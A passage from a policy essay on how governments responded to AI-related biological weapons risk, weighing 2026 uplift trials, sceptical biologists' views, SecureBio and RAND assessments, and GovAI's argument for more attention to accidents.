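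The order of events limits how much the newer evidence can explain. The Action Plan and the European code both came out in July 2025, seven months before the two large trials appeared in February 2026. The laboratory trial was fairly reassuring, while the other was alarming. If officials had followed results in both directions, some government might have cited the laboratory trial as a reason to wait. None appears to have done so, and the American and British measures later that year were more ambitious than before. This is defensible, since preparation takes years and the laboratory trial tested models that were already out of date. But it means officials were responding to a forecast, much as they had in 2023, though with better grounds for it.

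Stronger evidence also does little to explain why the UK paid for a laboratory and the US tightened rules on DNA purchases, while the EU relied on laws it had already written or proposed.

Some biologists still think the danger is overstated. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both have experience with AI and synthetic virus design. He describes the sceptics as arguing that viruses are so hard to design that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and that even a state would struggle to assemble the expertise to produce them. Kaelber himself thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in worrying ways, but can't invent new ones from nothing or replace laboratory supplies. He also considers specialist design tools more important than chatbots. If he is right, the companies' disclosures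 are a poor guide to where the danger lies.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) respond directly to the sceptics' argument about skill. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to protect them. They write for SecureBio and draw on their colleagues' years of laboratory work, so their evidence is informed testimony, not measurement. The paper also leaves open how many people with those skills want to do harm, which no uplift trial can measure.

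RAND staff helped put the risk on Washington's agenda, but Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's August 2026 report on countermeasures, told Owens (2026) for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She still wanted several layers of protection, including restricted access to the most dangerous biological data.

Another criticism is that governments focus too much on deliberate misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that accidents deserve relatively more attention because AI will lead more people to attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories with no wish to hurt anyone. The two companies' 2025 ratings assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon, not the risk of accidents.
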